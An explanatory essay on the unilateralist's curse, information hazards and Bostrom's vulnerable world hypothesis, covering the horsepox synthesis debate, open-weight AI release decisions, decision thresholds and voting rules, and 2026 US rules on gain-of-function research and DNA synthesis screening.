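Lewis had good reason to phrase the diagnosis as a question in the article's subtitle, because nobody knows how many other laboratories could have done the work and chose not to. The motives were also mixed. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine, funded the research, and Noyce and Evans were paid consultants to the company when they answered their critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall point out in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that a successful vaccine could qualify for American incentives that speed up regulatory review. Evans and Noyce may sincerely have thought the work beneficial, but the model assumes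 that nobody acts from self-interest.

The journals' decisions fit the model somewhat better. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and Tonix announced it in March 2017. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* reports that several people had written to journals urging them not to publish. Authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so the most permissive editor decides whether it is published. But the two rejections don't show that the editors thought the paper was dangerous, since journals reject papers for many other reasons.

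It is also uncertain how much harm publication did. Noyce and Evans themselves write that the work shows that probably no viral pathogen is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. In reply to the more alarming readings, DiEuliis and colleagues say that making such viruses remains difficult even with the paper, which rules out some potential attackers. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) treats the experiment as an information hazard whose implications the press spread further.

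The outcry did not stop Tonix. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that almost nobody reacted when the company announced in January 2020 that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. This avoided more publicity for the method, but it also meant the company faced little pressure to justify the work.

### What Lewis and colleagues recommend

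Lewis and colleagues conclude from the mousepox, influenza and botulinum cases that people should anticipate hazards before the work begins, ask how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

Official lists of dangerous organisms and experiments help anticipate hazards but miss some. The paper suggests looking for information that adds a lot to what is already available, especially if it supplies the hardest missing piece of a weapon or makes up for something attackers lack. That piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. A fact can also become more dangerous later, when the technique it depends on gets cheaper. Deciding early also helps when any one person could reveal the information, because fewer people have it at that stage.

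Whom the information helps depends on who the attackers are likely to be. A few sophisticated attackers probably already know an easily discovered fact, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But if there are many unskilled attackers, the same fact may get them past an obstacle they could not overcome alone. On this test, the authors consider mousepox a more serious hazard than botulinum toxin H, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization.

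Disclosure can be partial. Researchers can screen people before giving them sensitive details, avoid drawing attention to possible misuse, or leave practical know-how out of a paper. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have drawbacks and may stop working as science becomes more accessible. The influenza case is even harder because secrecy hinders both attackers and the people watching for a natural pandemic.

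The paper usually favours caution when the danger is uncertain, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. It also says that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and the botulinum case shows how caution can prevent people from getting that information. Two careful people could follow all three recommendations and still disagree about whether to publish, and the more optimistic one could then act alone.

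### Open-weight AI models

AI developers face a similar choice when they publish a model's weights, the files that let other people run and modify it. A developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The removal cut the model's score on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the released version was still much better at these tasks than its predecessor. Moonshot also argued that open weights help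 defenders check old software, and that closed models already available for at least three months were more capable.

Moonshot did much of what Lewis and colleagues recommend, but it decided on its own whether to release its model. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that such releases depend solely on the developer's judgment because there are no shared standards. If several companies have similarly capable models, the 2016 model implies that the least cautious company will determine what everyone can download. Many developers may not know how dangerous their models are. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, while most met none.

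Withholding a model can also fail to stop the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model after an average of 1.05 years, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. In that case, withholding the model could leave defenders about four and a half months behind. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because release would also help less skilled attackers who could not have found a substitute.

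## Which safeguards do the three papers support, and what is said against them?

The safeguards in the three papers range in strength from a moral rule that well-meaning people should distrust their own judgment to constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. These safeguards restrain different people. The moral rule may hold back a scientist who wants to do good, but it won't stop a terrorist. Police who can stop the terrorist can do little about a government that is about to launch a nuclear strike.

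### Acting alone less often

Under the principle of conformity, well-meaning people in a unilateralist situation should act alone less often. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this: people can deliberate together, correct their own estimates, or keep their estimates but defer to the group when they act.

Deliberation is the natural first step, because people who share their data and reasoning may find that they no longer disagree. But it can be slow and expensive, and participants may not know who the others are. Even well-informed people often still disagree after long discussion.

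A scientist who can't consult anyone can still ask when their own decision would matter. It matters only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise a colleague will publish anyway. If everyone else does hold back, that is a reason to think that publishing is a mistake, so the scientist should publish only if their estimate of its value is high enough to outweigh that evidence. Careful bidders at auctions make the same correction when they offer less than they think an item is worth.

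Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an initiative's value should be before they act on it. They assume that the true values of possible initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that people's errors in estimating them do too. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

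Suppose four people could each release something harmful, with V* = −1. If each acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a release is about 50 per cent. If each acts only on an estimate above 1, a release requires an error greater than 2. Each person has a 2.3 per cent chance of making such an error, so the chance of a release is 1 − 0.977^4, or about 9 per cent. The higher threshold makes little difference when a release would be clearly good. At V* = +1, it lowers the chance that somebody acts from nearly 100 to 94 per cent. When the benefit is modest, at V* = +0.5, the chance falls further, from 99 to 77 per cent.

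Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could apply this method. It requires knowing roughly how many others could act and how reliable everyone's estimates are, and the value of a real decision is seldom a single number.

Even if everyone could reason this well, they would escape only part of the curse. Suppose fifteen people must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and their private impressions are right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a bad paper comes out 99 per cent of the time. A rational person would notice this and stay silent. But if everyone stays silent regardless of their impression, their silence is no longer evidence of anything, and each person has a reason to trust their own impression again. In the stable solution, each person with a favourable impression publishes with a probability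 of about 15 per cent. A bad paper then comes out about 43 per cent of the time, and adding more people hardly changes this. If the same fifteen people took a majority vote instead, a bad paper would come out 2 per cent of the time.

People who defer to the group can keep their own opinion of the initiative, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, although nobody would correct that person's mistakes. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, or to hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would vote in favour.

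The table compares these approaches for five people on the same assumptions, under which the best threshold for five is about 1.13.

| Rule that all five follow | Chance of a harmful step (V* = −1) | Chance of a beneficial step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on your own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| Let the tallest person decide | 16% | 84% |
| Wait for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Hold a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
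| Pool all estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |

These results depend on everyone complying. If one of the five ignores the vote and acts on their own estimate, the chance of a harmful step goes back up to at least 16 per cent.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out. The millions of people a project would affect may also have a claim to vote. But it seems unfair to count the vote of a country that plans to go ahead even if it loses. Bostrom and colleagues raise these problems without settling them.

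Armstrong sees less need for such rules where institutions already restrain people. He finds it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because countries now expect to negotiate about such actions, and negotiating makes them share information. He also points out that a market economy needs entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from the attempts.

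Armstrong is less reassured by the influenza experiments. When critics challenged them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by people with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Those methods developed for ordinary research problems, and he sees no reason to think they suit a small chance of an enormous disaster.

### Alternatives to secrecy

In the 2011 paper, Bostrom lists several responses to an information hazard that are milder than suppressing the information. People can ignore the hazard, insure against some of the losses, or put less effort into discovering certain things. When the danger comes from people having only part of the information, the best response may be to give them the rest.

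Bostrom is wary of secrecy because it has often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz also thought that a country that chose openness on its own, at least in peacetime, would end up militarily stronger. If Kantrowitz was right, officials who hold secrets are poor judges of what should stay secret. Bostrom thinks scholars are biased too, since they are very likely to believe that their own field deserves support.

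Bostrom ends "Information Hazards" with two possible policies and does not choose between them. Society could decide which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede, and give outsiders a say in the decision. It could also keep an almost unlimited commitment to free inquiry and accept that this will sometimes do harm.

### Controlling materials and the order of inventions

In 2019, Bostrom recommended specific controls on biotechnology, including background checks on laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists and better tracking of equipment. He also suggested that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, instead of people buying their own synthesis machines. Unlike the principle of conformity, these controls can obstruct someone who wants to do harm. But they fail if the ingredients are already widely available, as glass and batteries are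 in the "easy nukes" scenario.

Bostrom also supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, funders could favour disease monitoring and air filtration, and scientists could refuse to work on laser methods of enriching uranium, which would make nuclear weapons easier to build. A scientist may object that somebody else will make the dangerous discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that research usually brings a discovery forward at least a little, and that research that didn't would be a waste of money. Even a month's delay could matter if defences were on the way. But delay won't solve the problem permanently if defences are always much harder to develop than the weapons.

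The United States adopted two policies of this general kind in 2026. In July it stopped funding what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties, and tightened oversight of foreign collaboration (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives the details. The policy bars federal money for seven categories of work, including experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible and re-creating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board will review projects that might fall under the ban, which funding agencies used to do themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years.

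Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

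The second policy, dated 5 November, covers synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence. New benchtop synthesizers must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to privately funded buyers, and two bills that could extend screening to them were still before Congress in mid-November.

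Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt said that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall noted that the policy does not apply outside the United States or cover the many machines already in use.

Both policies depend on federal funding, so they mostly restrain professional scientists, who are the people most likely to mean well and misjudge a risk. Someone planning an attack is less likely to have a federal grant, so screening will hinder them only if suppliers screen all their customers, which the policy encourages but does not require.

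Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for selling in the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty, since suppliers abroad may have a commercial reason to comply. Hopkins also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that public information should not make it easy to tell which suppliers are lax. This avoids an attention hazard but also spares those suppliers public criticism.

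### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks controls like these are a sensible start but would protect against only some black balls. He argues that a general defence would need far more effective preventive policing within states and far stronger governance between them.

Preventive policing is mainly for type-1 vulnerabilities, where individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If the software detects suspicious activity, an officer watches the feed and may question the wearer or send police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. He deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind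 readers of the other uses such a system could have.

Surveillance helps much less with type-2a vulnerabilities, where states themselves have a reason to attack. It might even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. The remedy is a global institution that can forbid an attack and enforce the ban. The same institution could make every country cut its emissions in a type-2b case, or compel a state to police its own population if a single pathogen released there could kill billions elsewhere. Neither policing nor governance would reliably prevent a type-0 accident, in which well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology because they have misjudged it.

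Bostrom considers building a surveillance system before a specific danger appears and leaving most of it unused. He argues against waiting because the system would take years to build, whereas a blogger could explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication. International agreement is even slower. After decades of fear of nuclear war, the superpowers had achieved only limited disarmament.

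Bostrom says that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to strengthen policing and governance, but he does not claim that this reason outweighs the reasons against doing so. The case for a worldwide system depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he gives no probability.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Pooling everyone's estimates gives the best results in the table, but it is dangerous if people need to discuss the secret itself. An imagined vote or a higher threshold for acting avoids this problem because nobody has to communicate, but these methods are less accurate. People often overestimate how many others agree with them, so an optimist may imagine a majority that does not exist.

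The 2016 and 2019 papers also differ about screening by scientific journals. In the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the curse. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom objects that a frustrated author could send the manuscript to a less demanding journal or post it online. Screening can still work if the author treats a rejection as a sign that they have misjudged the risk, but it does little to stop an author who is sure that the editors are wrong.

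The curse also arises between countries. If scientists defer to national law, the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. A treaty that every state must ratify has the opposite problem, because a single state can veto it. A majority vote avoids both problems, but only if the losing states accept the result, which may require an institution strong enough to force them.

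As far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, Bostrom writes, such force could in theory come from a single superpower, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of conformity, under which a well-meaning state should not rely on its own judgment against the rest. A world with one decision-maker would technically be free of the curse, just as a group is when its tallest member decides. But the other countries could not outvote the superpower when it was wrong, and they would never have agreed to the arrangement.

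### Has acting alone mostly done good?

One of the 2019 paper's milder suggestions is better support for whistleblowers, who often act alone against their colleagues' wishes. Bostrom and colleagues had already discussed the difficulty this creates. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

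The first reply is that the vote could include more people, since many outsiders might have wanted the documents released. Including them would justify Ellsberg's leak, but it would also make the principle easier to evade, because someone determined to act can usually think of a wider group that would approve. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures.

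The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle more generally. It points out that the paper's 2013 draft acknowledged that following the principle might have led Galileo to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version left this out. It also cites other people who did good by acting independently, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis.

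Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, are weak counterexamples to the advice to defer to the majority. Their opponents did not share their goals, so the curse does not apply to them. Semmelweis is a stronger counterexample, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but many rejected his evidence that handwashing prevented deadly infections. A doctor who deferred to the majority would have given up handwashing.

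Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm so far. They suggest that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, and that a bias towards acting alone partly corrected this. The old deference may have largely gone now that scientists win prizes for originality. The essay answers that dissenters still risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions. Neither side measures how strong these pressures are, and they probably vary between fields.

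The essay allows for caution about weapons technology, but says that its harms are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. The disputes over mousepox and H5N1 count against this, because well-meaning experts disagreed sharply about how much harm publication would do.

### Could surveillance create the danger it is meant to prevent?

Bostrom concedes that mass surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute anyone who is different. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible. Even a surveillance system left on standby would be dangerous, and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the hands of people who would misuse it out of panic,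 malice or misplaced confidence.

One of Bostrom's answers is to design the system so that several independent parties must approve its use and each official sees only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the project made totalitarianism somewhat more likely. But he admits that he does not know how likely the safeguards are to work, and that even a well-run system might inspire other governments to build one without safeguards.

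In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that repression could also enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual, and that expanded surveillance could radicalize more people even if its creators meant well. He would rather reduce the residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people.

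A novel can illustrate this process but can't show how common it is. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling or halving the residual would change the risk only slightly. That weakens the objection to surveillance and, equally, the case for deradicalization as an alternative.

Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part because they understand how the main parts work together. Such a map would make differential technological development much easier, since funders would know which research to avoid. But if the map leaked, it would be a severe attention hazard, because it would show an attacker where to look.
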